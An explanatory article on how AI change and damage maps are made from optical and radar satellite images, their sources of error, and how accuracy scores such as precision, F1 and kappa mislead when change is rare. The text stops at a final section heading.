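# The reliability of AI change maps from satellite imagery in urban planning and disaster response

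## How satellite images become a map of change

A change map marks where buildings or land differ between two dates. In an AI change map, a trained computer model makes the marks from the images, and a person sometimes checks them. A damage map is a change map that gives each building a damage class or score after an earthquake, flood, storm or fire.

City governments use change maps to keep up with construction. In *UrbanCDNet*, Omar and Park (2026) describe a change detector they built for Korean cities and list redevelopment monitoring, permit inspection, map updating and screening for unauthorised building among its uses. In July 2026, Mumbai's municipal corporation approved a plan to explore using AI, drones and satellite images to find illegal structures early (Bhujbal, 2026, *BMC Approves AI, Drone, Satellite Tech To Detect Illegal Constructions And Encroachments*).

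After a disaster, civil protection agencies and aid organisations use change maps. Their first decisions, made within hours, are where to send rescue teams, how much shelter to stage and how to route aid. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), a report on Microsoft's damage-mapping platform, gives these decisions as the reason speed matters so much. Other uses come later. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the United Nations Development Programme used damage maps to work out how much debris there was and where it lay, according to UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab.

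### Optical and radar images

An optical satellite records reflected sunlight, like a camera. A radar satellite sends microwaves to the ground and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, rain and snow. Radar images are harder to read, though, because geometric distortions and a grainy noise called speckle blur the outlines of buildings and hide fine detail (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*).

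Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites take optical images at 10 metres per pixel and return to the same place about every five days. Commercial satellites reach 0.3 metres per pixel. A house 10 metres square fills one pixel in a Sentinel-2 image and about 1,100 in a 0.3-metre image. The single pixel may change colour when the roof falls in, but it shows no shape that a person or a model could recognise as a collapsed roof. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the coarser images as a complement to very sharp ones, which are often hard to get.

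The image resolution needed depends on the damage being mapped. *The 2023 Copernicus Emergency Management Service On-Demand Mapping Earthquake Workshop* (Ceccato, Pekel and colleagues, 2024) records one of the European Union's mapping contractors as saying that its usual images were adequate for identifying destroyed buildings, but that judging possible damage with confidence requires a resolution of 30 centimetres or finer. According to the same report, mappers waited several days for 30-centimetre images after the 2023 earthquakes in Afghanistan, and cloud and snow hampered the work in Türkiye. In Myanmar in 2025, cloud also delayed Microsoft's mapping team until another satellite could photograph the ground, according to AM 590 The Answer's *AI and satellites help aid workers respond to Myanmar earthquake damage*.

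Radar images offer less detail but allow fast, cheap comparisons over large areas. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Colombia in August 2026, the World Food Programme (WFP) ran an automated comparison of Sentinel-1 radar images from before and after the earthquake. It assessed 2.1 million buildings across 150,000 square kilometres in under five hours, for less than $20 (WFP, 2026). The comparison flags possible damage, with far less evidence for each flag than a sharp photograph would give.

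The damage proxy map, a common radar product, uses coherence, which measures how closely the radar echoes from one spot match between two satellite passes. Coherence is high over an undisturbed city. If it drops sharply between the last pass before an earthquake and the first one after, something at that spot has probably moved. The passes must share the same viewing geometry. The drop does not show how severe the damage is, but it can help analysts decide where to look. Ceccato and colleagues describe a 2022 earthquake in Indonesia for which haze and cloud had spoiled the optical images. The press reported damage that was missing from the satellite maps, and a damage proxy map then led the analysts to an area they had not concentrated on.

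The two earthquakes that struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026 illustrate the trade-off. Radar data from the next day indicated that about 58,870 buildings were likely damaged or destroyed across the entire affected region, according to Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage*. Sharp optical images followed between 26 and 29 June, and the AI maps made from them covered six separate areas with about 220,000 buildings. Those maps are in *2026 Venezuela earthquake* (2026), a public dataset that relies mainly on tools from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a volunteer mapping organisation.

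### Three ways to find a change

The most intuitive method classifies the image from each date separately and then compares the results. A model labels every pixel of the older image as building or not building, does the same for the newer image, and software lists the differences. Element 84, a geospatial software company, calls this the post-classification approach and notes that the model needs examples of buildings, which are plentiful, but no examples of change. However, errors from both dates carry over into the comparison. Suppose the model labels 95% of places correctly at each date and its mistakes are independent. An unchanged place is then falsely marked as changed whenever exactly one of its two labels is wrong, which happens 9.5% of the time.

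A second method feeds both images to one network, which learns from labelled examples of change. An earlier, cruder method, image differencing, subtracts one image's pixel values from the other's. Changes in lighting and season easily distort the result (*CGCCE-Net*, 2025), because a low winter sun alters almost every pixel in a city. Modern networks compare learned features instead. In Omar and Park's detector, which works on aerial photographs, the same encoder turns each image into grids of numbers that describe texture and edges at several scales. The network then compares the two images' grids by their plain difference, by their difference after a normalisation that reduces the effect of brightness and contrast, and by their similarity. A learned gate weights each comparison at each spot, favouring the plain difference where a building has clearly appeared and the normalised one where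 the images differ mostly in light and shadow.

The third method uses only the post-event image. This is probably a disadvantage when a clean pair of images is available, but clean pairs are scarce in an emergency. The older image may be missing, or years out of date, so that every house built since then looks like change. Cioppa and colleagues argue that operational damage mapping should rely mainly on the later image and treat the earlier one as a bonus. HASTE works this way, using a model that analysts train anew for each disaster.

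The third method cannot tell new damage from old. A house that collapsed ten years ago can look the same as one that collapsed yesterday, which matters in places like Syria, where the 2023 earthquakes hit towns that war had already damaged. The method hardly works by itself for city planning, because only an older image or map layer can show that a house is new.

### One house, from image to mark

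In an invented example, an earthquake has brought down part of the roof of a house measuring 12 metres by 10. In an image at 0.5 metres per pixel, the roof covers 480 pixels. The first two steps below are used by systems that compare images from two dates. The later steps follow HASTE's pixel-based method, which is typical of damage mapping.

Mapping change starts with satellite images, and the first source of error is the date an image was taken. The Ceccato report describes a roof in Zagreb that looked extensively damaged in drone images after the 2020 earthquake. A satellite image taken three days later showed a different scene because workers had cleared debris and made repairs. Cloud and deep shadow can also hide a house completely.

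Software then aligns the new image with the old one so that each pixel covers the same ground in both. Tall objects can still appear to move if the satellite's viewing angle has changed. If the earlier image was taken from directly overhead and the new one at 20 degrees from the vertical, a roof 6 metres up will appear to shift by about 2 metres, or four pixels, even when the streets line up perfectly. That shift exposes a strip of 80 pixels on one side of the house and covers another 80 on the opposite side, producing 160 pixels of apparent change for a roof of 480. Omar and Park added a component to their network that learns small local shifts to address this problem.

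The model then scores every pixel for each class, typically background, intact building and damaged building, and assigns the pixel to the class with the highest score. Suppose it labels 288 of the roof's 480 pixels as damaged. Shadows and changes of tone produce errors at this step, as do imprecise edges. Omar and Park describe predictions that are roughly in the right place but extend onto neighbouring roofs, roads and cast shadows.

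So far there are only coloured pixels. To turn them into a statement about a house, the software lays a building footprint over them, the outline of that building in an existing map layer, and computes

damage fraction = pixels predicted damaged inside the footprint ÷ valid pixels inside the footprint

which for this house is 288 ÷ 480, or 0.60. The footprint layer brings errors of its own. OpenStreetMap, a common source, depends on volunteers, and Cioppa and colleagues warn of omissions and outdated outlines, above all where cities grow fast. A house with no footprint gets no mark, however plainly the image shows its ruin.

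A footprint can also be a few metres out of place. HASTE therefore computes the damage fraction three times, using the original outline and outlines widened by 10 and 20 metres. The wider outlines also catch rubble that has spilled outwards. But a 10-metre margin enlarges this house's area from 120 to about 874 square metres, most of it street, garden and other people's houses. If all the damaged pixels lie on the house itself, its damage fraction falls from 0.60 to about 0.08. An intact house can also get a damage fraction above zero if the neighbour's house has collapsed.

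The last automatic step is to apply a threshold, the score above which a building is marked as damaged. With the unwidened footprint, the house appears on the map as damaged at a threshold of 0.5 but would not at 0.7.

A person may then review the result. In Venezuela, volunteers compared predictions with the images, and by 2 July 2026 they had finished one area, La Guaira. According to the dataset, its per-building results are advisory and its totals for small neighbourhood cells are more reliable. This distinction is sensible because errors can arise at many steps in the process.

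### The expert mapping services

For most of the past two decades, disaster agencies got their damage maps from people who read images. Two services matter most here.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre manages the European Union's Copernicus Emergency Management Service (CEMS). The service's Rapid Mapping team works around the clock and delivers maps in 24 to 48 hours on average, and within five days at most. A slower branch, Risk and Recovery Mapping, takes days to weeks and can wait for better images (Ceccato and Rosales Sanchez, 2025, *CEMS On-Demand Mapping*). Only authorised users can trigger the service directly, so local authorities and aid groups have to go through one of them, according to UN-SPIDER's *Copernicus Emergency Management Service (EMS)*. After the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria, CEMS started work within four hours and released its first damage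 map, of the town of Afşin, after 40 hours. By 10 February, four days after the first earthquake, it had delivered 53 maps (Spruyt, 2023).

The United Nations Satellite Centre, UNOSAT, has run a similar service for humanitarian agencies since 2001. Its analysts compare high-resolution images from before and after a disaster and mark the damaged buildings by hand. Bromley, Jauer and Matias report in *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response* that the analysts struggle to meet demand, and that aid agencies often cannot wait for a full survey and have to choose which areas to map first.

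Analysts also make errors when they read images by eye. UN-SPIDER's *Copernicus Risk and Recovery Mapping* gives a CEMS damage map of Zagreb an estimated accuracy of "85% or better" because analysts interpreted recognisable items in very sharp images. This figure is based on how well the method is expected to work, and a count of correctly marked buildings would be better evidence. Participants at the 2023 workshop considered it well known that satellite-based maps underestimate building damage, no matter who reads the images.

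UNOSAT has since moved part of the work to AI. In the workflow that Bromley and colleagues describe, one Google model outlines the buildings and a second gives a quick first indication of where damage is worst. Analysts then label a sample of buildings, software adjusts a third model to those labels and scores the rest, and an analyst corrects the result before release. In tests on nine past disasters, the workflow covered seven times the area and cut the time to a first rough assessment to under a day. UNOSAT began using the system in late 2025. For Hurricane Melissa it gave preliminary scores to more than 385,000 buildings, and UN Global Pulse reports a similarity of 0.84 to 0.94 with maps hand-drawn by analysts, where 1 means identical. This score measures agreement between two readings of satellite images, and both would miss damage that no image shows.

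CEMS has been slower to change. According to Salamon (2026), in *Examples from the Copernicus Emergency Management Service*, it was still investigating in June 2026 whether AI could speed up and improve damage assessment after earthquakes and storms. Later that year, Cioppa and colleagues wrote that human experts still produce most damage maps.

### Correct marks, false alarms and misses

Whether a person or a program marks the map, each building on it falls into one of four groups. A correct mark is a damaged building that is marked, and a false alarm is an undamaged building that is marked. A miss is a damaged building left unmarked, and a correct non-mark is an undamaged building left unmarked. The same groups apply to construction, with "changed" in place of "damaged".

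The table shows ten invented buildings with the threshold at 0.5. Building 3 is the house from the example above.

| Building | Damage fraction | Really damaged? | Marked? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes | yes | correct mark |
| 2 | 0.80 | yes | yes | correct mark |
| 3 | 0.60 | yes | yes | correct mark |
| 4 | 0.55 | no | yes | false alarm |
| 5 | 0.52 | no | yes | false alarm |
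| 6 | 0.35 | yes | no | miss |
| 7 | 0.32 | no | no | correct non-mark |
| 8 | 0.15 | no | no | correct non-mark |
| 9 | 0.05 | no | no | correct non-mark |
| 10 | 0.00 | no | no | correct non-mark |

Precision is the share of marked buildings that are really damaged, here 3 of 5, or 60%. For an inspector who visits every marked building, it is the fraction of visits that will find damage. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of damaged buildings that the map marks, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of undamaged buildings that the map leaves unmarked, here 4 of 6, or 67%. Prevalence is the share of all buildings in the town that are damaged, here 4 of 10, or 40%. It doesn't depend on the map. Real prevalence is usually much lower. In Omar and Park's Korean test images, about 7% of the pixels had changed on average. Their detector had 73% precision and 77% recall on those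 images, counted by pixel rather than by building.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At 0.3, the map marks buildings 1 to 7, which raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 57% and specificity to 50%. At 0.7, it marks only buildings 1 and 2. Both are damaged, but the map misses half of the damaged buildings, including the example house.

Choices made during training can also raise recall while lowering precision. In an older experiment on Sentinel-2 images, Element 84 doubled the weight that training gave to changed pixels. Recall rose from 40% to 75%, and precision fell from 61% to 23%.

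The same score also means different things for different models. Omar and Park used a separate set of images to pick the best threshold for each of five networks before the final test. The thresholds ran from 0.30 to 0.90, so a pixel that scores 0.6 would count as changed with one network and as unchanged with another.

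## What counts as change or damage, and what can be seen from above

The "Really damaged?" column in the table of ten buildings had a yes or no for each one. Real buildings are hard to label this way because people use "changed" and "damaged" for four different things: a difference between two images, a physical change on the ground, structural damage, and a fact that matters to a decision, such as that a house is unsafe, uninhabitable or unauthorised.

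Differences between satellite images, physical changes to a building and structural damage often occur without one another. In July a tree in full leaf covers half of a bungalow's roof, and in January the whole roof is visible. The images differ, although the building hasn't changed. If the owner then paints the roof white, the building has physically changed and so has nearly every roof pixel, but the structure is as sound as before. Structural damage can also occur with hardly any difference between the images. An earthquake can crush the ground floor of a block of flats so that the upper storeys drop together, with the roof still intact.

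Decisions often depend on facts that no satellite image shows. A building extension looks the same from above with or without a permit, and only the permit register shows whether it has one. An undamaged house can be unsafe because the tower next door is leaning over it. UN-Habitat's *Field Guide* (2019) therefore explains how volunteer structural engineers should check on site whether a building is usable after an earthquake. After a flood, a home's damage class can depend on how far the water got inside. The *Damage Assessment Operations Manual* from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, puts a home in its mildest class, "affected", if water entered the crawl space or basement but spared the essential living space and the mechanical equipment. A satellite image may show water around the house, but not how far it got inside.

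### Three damage scales

xBD is the main public dataset for training and testing damage models. It has satellite images from 19 disasters and four damage levels, which Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, reproduce in full. Copernicus analysts use the classes in IWG-SEM's *Building Damage Assessment Chapter* (2018), a guideline from an international working group of emergency mapping organisations. EMS-98, the European Macroseismic Scale, comes from earthquake science. Its five damage grades describe cracks and failures that an inspector can see by walking around and through a building, and ICGC's *European Macroseismic Scale 1998 (EMS-98)*, a page from Catalonia's mapping and geology institute, lists them. The rows below match only roughly.

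| Severity | xBD | Copernicus (IWG-SEM) | EMS-98, masonry buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or slight | No damage: no sign of water, burning or structural damage | No visible damage: walls standing, roof virtually whole | Grade 1: hairline cracks in very few walls. Grade 2: cracks in many walls, chimneys partly collapsed |
| Moderate | Minor damage: roof parts missing, visible cracks, partly burnt, or water around the building | Damaged: roof largely whole, but tiles or chimney lost or much debris around the building | Grade 3: large cracks in most walls, roof tiles detached |
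| Heavy | Major damage: part of a wall or roof collapsed, or water or mud around the building | Damaged: part of the roof collapsed and walls badly failed | Grade 4: walls badly failed, roofs and floors partly failed |
| Destroyed | Destroyed: collapsed, scorched, gone, or at least partly covered by water or mud | Destroyed: more than half collapsed, or one part collapsed to the ground floor | Grade 5: total or near-total collapse |
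| Doubt | no such class | Possibly damaged | no such grade |

The scales can give the block of flats with the crushed ground floor very different ratings. On EMS-98, the collapse of a concrete building's ground floor is grade 5, the highest grade. If the roof is whole and the remaining walls look upright, an analyst working from a satellite image would be following the guideline correctly in calling the same block "no visible damage". IWG-SEM warns users that buildings in this class may have structural damage that no vertical satellite image can reveal, at any resolution.

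For floods, xBD classes "water surrounding structure" as minor damage and "surrounded by water/mud" as major damage, and two people are unlikely to draw that line in the same place. A house standing in water with only a wet crawl space could be "major damage" in xBD but "affected" under FEMA's definitions.

EMS-98 also has twelve intensity degrees, which are easy to confuse with its damage grades. Grünthal (1998) explains in *European Macroseismic Scale 1998* that an intensity value describes how strongly a village, a small town or part of a larger town shook. It does not give the damage grade of any single house.

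"Possibly damaged" records the analyst's doubt, so it has no counterpart in the other two scales. IWG-SEM reserves it for buildings that are hard to judge, either because the image is poor or because the only clue is indirect, such as a little rubble nearby. A sharper image can move a house out of this class even if the house hasn't changed, so it is a mistake to count the class as a mild grade of damage. Suppose a map marks 40 buildings in a town as destroyed, 60 as damaged and 150 as possibly damaged. The total number destroyed or damaged is 100 if all the doubtful buildings are intact and 250 if they are all damaged. According to Cioppa and colleagues, the makers of BRIGHT, another public dataset, suggest treating such buildings as intact. That gives the lower total, and an agency worried about leaving people without aid might reasonably prefer to report the range.

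Copernicus used five damage classes based on EMS-98 until October 2017. Cotrufo, Sandu and colleagues (2018), in *Building damage assessment scale tailored to remote sensing vertical imagery*, showed why these classes worked badly. They compared maps of five Italian towns and villages, which Copernicus analysts had made from a 0.5-metre satellite image after the August 2016 earthquake, with aerial photographs at 0.1 metres. In Illica, the analysts had correctly classified 27 of 36 completely destroyed buildings but only 2 of 31 highly damaged ones. Merging the middle classes raised the overall share of correct labels there from 51% to 62%. The aerial photographs were also taken from above, so the comparison leaves out any damage that neither image showed.

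### Labelling crops, pixels or buildings

Even with an agreed scale, someone has to decide what the labels apply to. Cioppa and colleagues found that studies define the task inconsistently. Some label image crops, small squares cut from a larger scene, according to whether they contain a damaged building. Others label every pixel or every building. Some studies also carry out a different task from the one they describe, for example by claiming to classify each building but training and testing the model on pixels.

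The choice of unit can greatly change the result. In a hypothetical industrial suburb, an earthquake damages a factory hall of 4,000 square metres and nine houses of 100 square metres each. A model marks the whole hall and misses every house. If the suburb is scored as a single image crop, recall is 100%, because the model correctly detects that the crop contains damage. Recall is 82% by pixel, because the model finds 4,000 of the 4,900 square metres of damaged roof. By building, the measure a rescue coordinator would care about, recall is 10%, because the model finds only one of the ten damaged buildings.

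The standard score for xBD, from the xView2 competition, is calculated by pixel and counts only pixels inside buildings when grading damage, according to *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026). A factory hall that covers as much ground as forty houses would therefore count as much as all forty together.

Dietrich, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *GeBDA*, scored the same model on real images both by building and by pixel. They adapted a general-purpose model that takes in images and text so that it writes out a box and a damage class for each building. They used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored 61.3 by building and 53.4 by pixel for minor damage, but 72.8 and 73.3 for major damage. The gap for minor damage may arise because large roofs count for more in the pixel score and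 because the building score covers only buildings the model located correctly. The boxy outlines cannot explain it, since correct boxes with correct classes would score over 99 by pixel.

Cioppa and colleagues favour labelling whole buildings, which seems right for emergency work. If each image crop is labelled instead, a "no" can mean an intact building or an empty field. Labelling by pixel merges adjoining houses of the same class, so counting them takes a further step, such as the footprint overlay that HASTE uses.

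### What an overhead image leaves out

Satellite images show collapsed and washed-away buildings fairly reliably. Partial damage is harder to detect because much of it is in the walls. An image taken from directly above shows only the thickness of a wall, not its face, and a 2-centimetre crack is a fifteenth of the width of a 0.3-metre pixel. Damage inside a building with an intact roof is invisible, and Robinson and colleagues state that HASTE's maps do not count it.

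A tilted view shows some walls but hides other things. The satellite image of the Italian towns had a viewing angle of 34 degrees from the vertical. At that angle, a 10-metre wall hides nearly 7 metres of whatever is behind it, which in a narrow lane may include the front of the next house. The walls on the far side of each building stay hidden, and the tilt makes the image less sharp.

Of the five places, the Copernicus analysts missed the largest share of damaged buildings in Accumoli, near the epicentre. The aerial photographs showed damage to 39 of its 153 buildings. The analysts, working from the tilted satellite image, had found one of these and marked the other 38 as not affected, including two that were completely destroyed. Cotrufo and colleagues attribute such misses partly to the 0.5-metre resolution and partly to a deadline of a few hours. The viewing angle probably contributed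 too.

Cloud can hide most of a town's buildings from a satellite. In the images that Robinson and colleagues used after Hurricane Melissa, it hid 65,000 of 110,000 building footprints in Black River, Jamaica, and 17,000 of 61,000 in Montego Bay. HASTE marks these buildings as unknown. Anyone who ignores that label and counts only the buildings marked as damaged is treating more than half of the buildings in Black River as undamaged.

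What an image shows also depends on when it was taken. After Cyclone Gezani struck Toamasina in Madagascar, the same team mapped parts of the city in February 2026 and again in late March. Many buildings classed as damaged on the February map were classed as undamaged on the March one. The maps alone don't show whether this was due to repair or clean-up, a change in visibility, or a disagreement between the two trained models.

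### Floodwater between buildings

Radar detects open floodwater well because smooth water reflects the beam away from the satellite and appears dark. In a street, the beam can bounce off the water onto a façade and back to the satellite, which makes the flooded street look bright. *ALTIS* (2026), a paper on assessing flood damage to individual properties, explains that methods that search for dark areas then classify the street as dry land. Buildings also block the beam. If it arrives at 35 degrees from the vertical, a 15-metre building hides about 10 metres of ground behind it, enough to cover a whole street.

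Coherence, the measure behind damage proxy maps, can also help detect floodwater around buildings. Buildings normally return a stable echo, and the water disturbs it even where the change in brightness is too small to detect. But according to *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge* (2026), moving vehicles, people and new construction can also disturb the echo. This makes coherence unreliable on busy streets.

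Optical images have no double bounce, but at moderate resolution they still make it hard to map floods in built-up areas. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits*, ran Prithvi-EO-2.0, a model from NASA and IBM, on 30-metre optical images of 19 floods between 2017 and 2025. They measured agreement with existing flood maps by intersection over union, which is the area that both maps mark as flooded divided by the area that at least one of them marks. Agreement was 52% on cropland, but in built-up areas it was 4% whatever the type of flood. One reason is that a 30-metre pixel can contain a street and the roofs on both sides of it.

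The 4% shows that satellite methods can produce almost completely different maps of where a town is flooded. It does not measure radar's performance or how much water the model missed, because the reference maps were also satellite products and may themselves have missed water between buildings.

In the same study, the model's scores also depended on which water the reference counted. Against a reference that counts only temporary floodwater, the model had an average precision of 49% and a recall of 90%. Against one that counts all surface water, including rivers and lakes, precision was 75% and recall was 60%. This second reference was available for 12 of the floods. Some of the apparent false alarms in the first comparison were probably permanent water.

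Sharper images should help. *Urban Flood Observations* (2026) is a dataset of 215 hand-labelled satellite images of 14 urban floods, at 3 metres per pixel. A 10-metre street is about three pixels wide at that resolution, so a model has some pixels that contain only street. But people drew the labels from satellite images, so water that tall buildings hide from the satellite is likely to be missing from the labels.

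### Which errors better models can remove

Better models can remove some of these errors, but not those caused by missing evidence in the image.

Guo and colleagues examined nine damage models on xBD and found that every one missed between a third and a half of the isolated damaged buildings, meaning those with damage to fewer than a quarter of their neighbours. To test whether such buildings were simply harder to see, the researchers cut damaged buildings out of their surroundings and pasted them, with their pixels unchanged, into undamaged neighbourhoods. Leaving floods aside, the models tested this way classified only 11% to 23% of these buildings as damaged. When the researchers pasted intact buildings among ruins, the models classified 73% to 87% of them as damaged.

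The buildings had not changed, so the models were classifying them largely by their surroundings. A model that received only the building and a narrow rim around it still recognised about 90% of the transplanted damaged buildings, so the damage was visible in the images and the errors came from the models. Dietrich and colleagues saw a similar failure in their own model, which sometimes gave every building in a mixed scene the same damage class.

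Guo and colleagues reduced this error by combining each of the nine models with two small ones that rely less on the surroundings. The number of transplanted intact buildings wrongly called damaged fell by 40% to 69%. The benefit for real isolated damage was less consistent, with one model's detection rate rising from 50% to 59% and another's falling from 68% to 65%. The problem may also be more common in practice than on the benchmark. Only 10% of damaged buildings in xBD's non-flood events have mostly intact surroundings, against 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes.

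Cotrufo and colleagues reread by eye the satellite image that Copernicus had used for the Italian village of Pescara del Tronto, with the new four-class scale and no deadline. Agreement with drone photographs rose from 60% to 81%. So the image contained information that was missed in the first reading, and a better model might extract it too. Yet only 42% of the buildings classed as "no visible damage" in the second reading also looked undamaged in the drone photographs. Some of the extra damage may have occurred in the two weeks between the images, but much of it was probably too small or too badly placed to be visible in the satellite image.

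xBD scores measure how closely a model agrees with people who labeled damage from satellite images, so even a perfect score would not show that the model had overcome this limit. A building with a crushed ground floor and an intact roof would probably be labeled "no damage", and a model that correctly called it destroyed would be marked wrong.

Some limits can only be overcome with a different image, such as a drone photograph of the façades or a satellite image taken later under a clear sky. A better model could also make better use of indirect clues. If a ground floor gives way and the roof drops by 3 metres, the building's shadow becomes 3 metres shorter when the sun is at 45 degrees, which is six pixels if each pixel covers 0.5 metres. Cotrufo and colleagues used shadows as a sign of height when they read their aerial photographs. The clue is useful only if the shadow falls on open, fairly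 level ground and the software accounts for the sun's position at each date.

Cracked columns don't change a building's shadow, so a model can only estimate the likelihood of such damage from evidence like the strength of the shaking, the type of building and the condition of its neighbours. The estimate may be quite good for a whole district, because damage clusters. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, removing the surroundings lowered a model's average F1 across the damage levels from 0.785 to 0.744. For a single house, though, the estimate can be badly wrong, as the nine models were about damaged buildings on intact streets.

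## What accuracy figures mean when change is rare

When few buildings have changed, a model can classify most buildings correctly and still produce a map on which most of the buildings marked as changed have not changed. This is because errors on a small share of the unchanged buildings can outnumber all the real changes.

### One model in two places

Suppose a city uses a model with 90% recall and 95% specificity to map 100,000 buildings, of which 1% have changed. The model correctly marks 900 of the 1,000 changed buildings as changed. It also marks 5% of the 99,000 unchanged buildings, which adds 4,950 false alarms. Only 900 of the 5,850 marked buildings have changed, so precision is about 15%.

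The same model then maps 100,000 buildings in a district where an earthquake has damaged 40% of them. Its precision there is 92%.

| | City, 1% changed | District, 40% changed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks | 900 | 36,000 |
| Misses | 100 | 4,000 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 3,000 |
| Correct non-marks | 94,050 | 57,000 |
| Precision | 15% | 92% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Overall accuracy of an empty map | 99% | 60% |

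Overall accuracy is the share of all buildings, marked or unmarked, that the map gets right. It is slightly higher in the city, even though five out of six marks there are wrong. A map that marked nothing would be 99% accurate there but would find no change. Foody, in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient in the assessment and comparison*, warns that overall accuracy can mislead in the same way for land cover maps, because change is typically rare. Damage maps also have this problem. On xBD, according to Cioppa and colleagues, a model that always answers "no damage" is right about 75% of the time. In one Turkish comparison, overall accuracy was 96% although the map missed half of the collapsed buildings.

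### How precision depends on prevalence

The general formula is

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For the city, precision is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. If only one building in a thousand had changed, precision would be 1.8%, and an inspector would visit about 57 marked buildings for each real change. At a prevalence of 5%, precision is 49%, and at 10% it is 67%.

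Change is harder to map reliably in routine city monitoring and at the edge of a disaster zone than in the worst-hit district, because a smaller share of buildings has changed. If 1% of buildings have changed and recall is still 90%, the model needs a specificity of 99.1% for half of the buildings it marks to have actually changed, and 99.9% for nine in ten.

This comparison assumes that recall and specificity are the same everywhere, which they probably aren't. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that recall is lower at the edge of a disaster zone, where damaged buildings stand among intact ones, and that specificity is lower among ruins. But precision is still higher in the worst-hit district because damage is so much more common there. Even if specificity there fell to 20%, precision would be 43%, nearly three times the city's figure.

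The prevalence of change can also vary widely within a single mapping project. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) gives the example of tropical deforestation, which is fairly rare worldwide but can range from none to total clearance at individual sites.

A published precision figure therefore applies only to places with a similar prevalence, but it can be recalculated for others. Omar and Park's detector was tested on images in which 7% of pixels had changed, and the results imply a specificity of about 98%. If recall and specificity stayed the same in a city where 1% of pixels had changed, precision would fall from 73% to about 27%. Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024), in *The Tile*, call this kind of recalculation a prior shift. The recalculation corrects only for the new prevalence, so unfamiliar roofs or light could lower precision further.

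### F1 and intersection over union

Researchers often replace overall accuracy with F1 or intersection over union (IoU). Both leave out the correct non-marks, so an empty map scores zero:

F1 = 2 × correct marks ÷ (2 × correct marks + false alarms + misses)

IoU = correct marks ÷ (correct marks + false alarms + misses)

The model in the example has an F1 of 0.26 and an IoU of 0.15 in the city, compared with an F1 of 0.91 and an IoU of 0.84 in the district. *ChangeJEPA* (2026), a paper on a recent change detector, reports these two scores alongside overall accuracy because unchanged pixels can keep accuracy high even when the model misses changed areas.

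Reporting IoU alongside F1 adds no information, since F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). The two scores always rank models in the same order, though Cioppa and colleagues remark that most developers don't know this.

Neither score shows whether the errors are false alarms or misses. A precision of 90% with a recall of 50% gives an F1 of 0.64, and so does the reverse. F1 looks like an even compromise between the two, but it isn't one when models are being ranked. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall*, showed that as the changed class becomes rarer, F1 comes to rank models exactly as precision does and recall stops mattering. When nearly everything has changed, F1 ranks them by recall alone. The reason is that, at a fixed prevalence, F1 puts models in the order of

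recall ÷ [(1 − specificity) + prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)]

When prevalence is close to zero, the last term nearly disappears, leaving the ratio of recall to the false alarm rate. This ratio also determines the ranking by precision.

The model in the example, Model A, can be compared with a Model B that has a recall of 30% and a specificity of 99.5%. In the city, Model B scores higher, with an F1 of 0.33 against Model A's 0.26, even though it misses 700 of the 1,000 changed buildings. Model A scores higher in the district, where its F1 is 0.91 and Model B's is 0.46.

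Mean IoU, common in damage mapping, averages the IoU of each class, which can make a model look better than it should. In the city, Model A has an IoU of 0.15 for changed buildings and 0.95 for unchanged ones, so its mean IoU is 0.55, while a map that marks no buildings as changed would get 0.50.

### Area under the ROC curve and Cohen's kappa

The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen changed building scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. The earlier table of ten buildings gives 24 pairs of one damaged and one undamaged building. The damaged building has the higher damage fraction in 22 of them, so the area is 0.92.

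If the town had 100 copies of each undamaged building, the area under the ROC curve would still be 0.92, but a threshold of 0.5 would produce 200 false alarms and precision would fall from 60% to 1.5%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that ROC plots can be deceptive in such cases because people misread specificity. In the city, a specificity of 95% meant 4,950 false alarms, far more than the percentage suggests. Cioppa and colleagues add that the area describes a set of classifiers, one for each threshold, whereas an emergency service has to use just one.

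Cohen's kappa tries to correct overall accuracy for lucky agreement:

kappa = (overall accuracy − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is a map's improvement in accuracy over chance agreement, divided by the largest improvement possible. Chance agreement is the accuracy expected from a map that places the same number of marks at random. It is 93.3% in the city, so Model A's accuracy of 95% gives a kappa of 0.25. In the district, kappa is 0.85. Kappa improves on overall accuracy by giving zero to an empty map, which would have high overall accuracy when change is rare.

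But kappa depends on how common change is as well as on how good the map is. Foody calculates that a map with 95% overall accuracy can have a kappa anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900. The lowest value occurs, for example, when 2,500 of 100,000 buildings have changed and the map misses all of them while marking 2,500 others. The highest occurs when half of the buildings have changed. Foody also argues that chance agreement is irrelevant to accuracy, and recommends reporting the accuracy of each class and the full table of correct and wrong labels. This seems right, because readers can calculate all the scores above from such a table except the area under the curve, which requires the results at every threshold.

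### The case against ranking by one score

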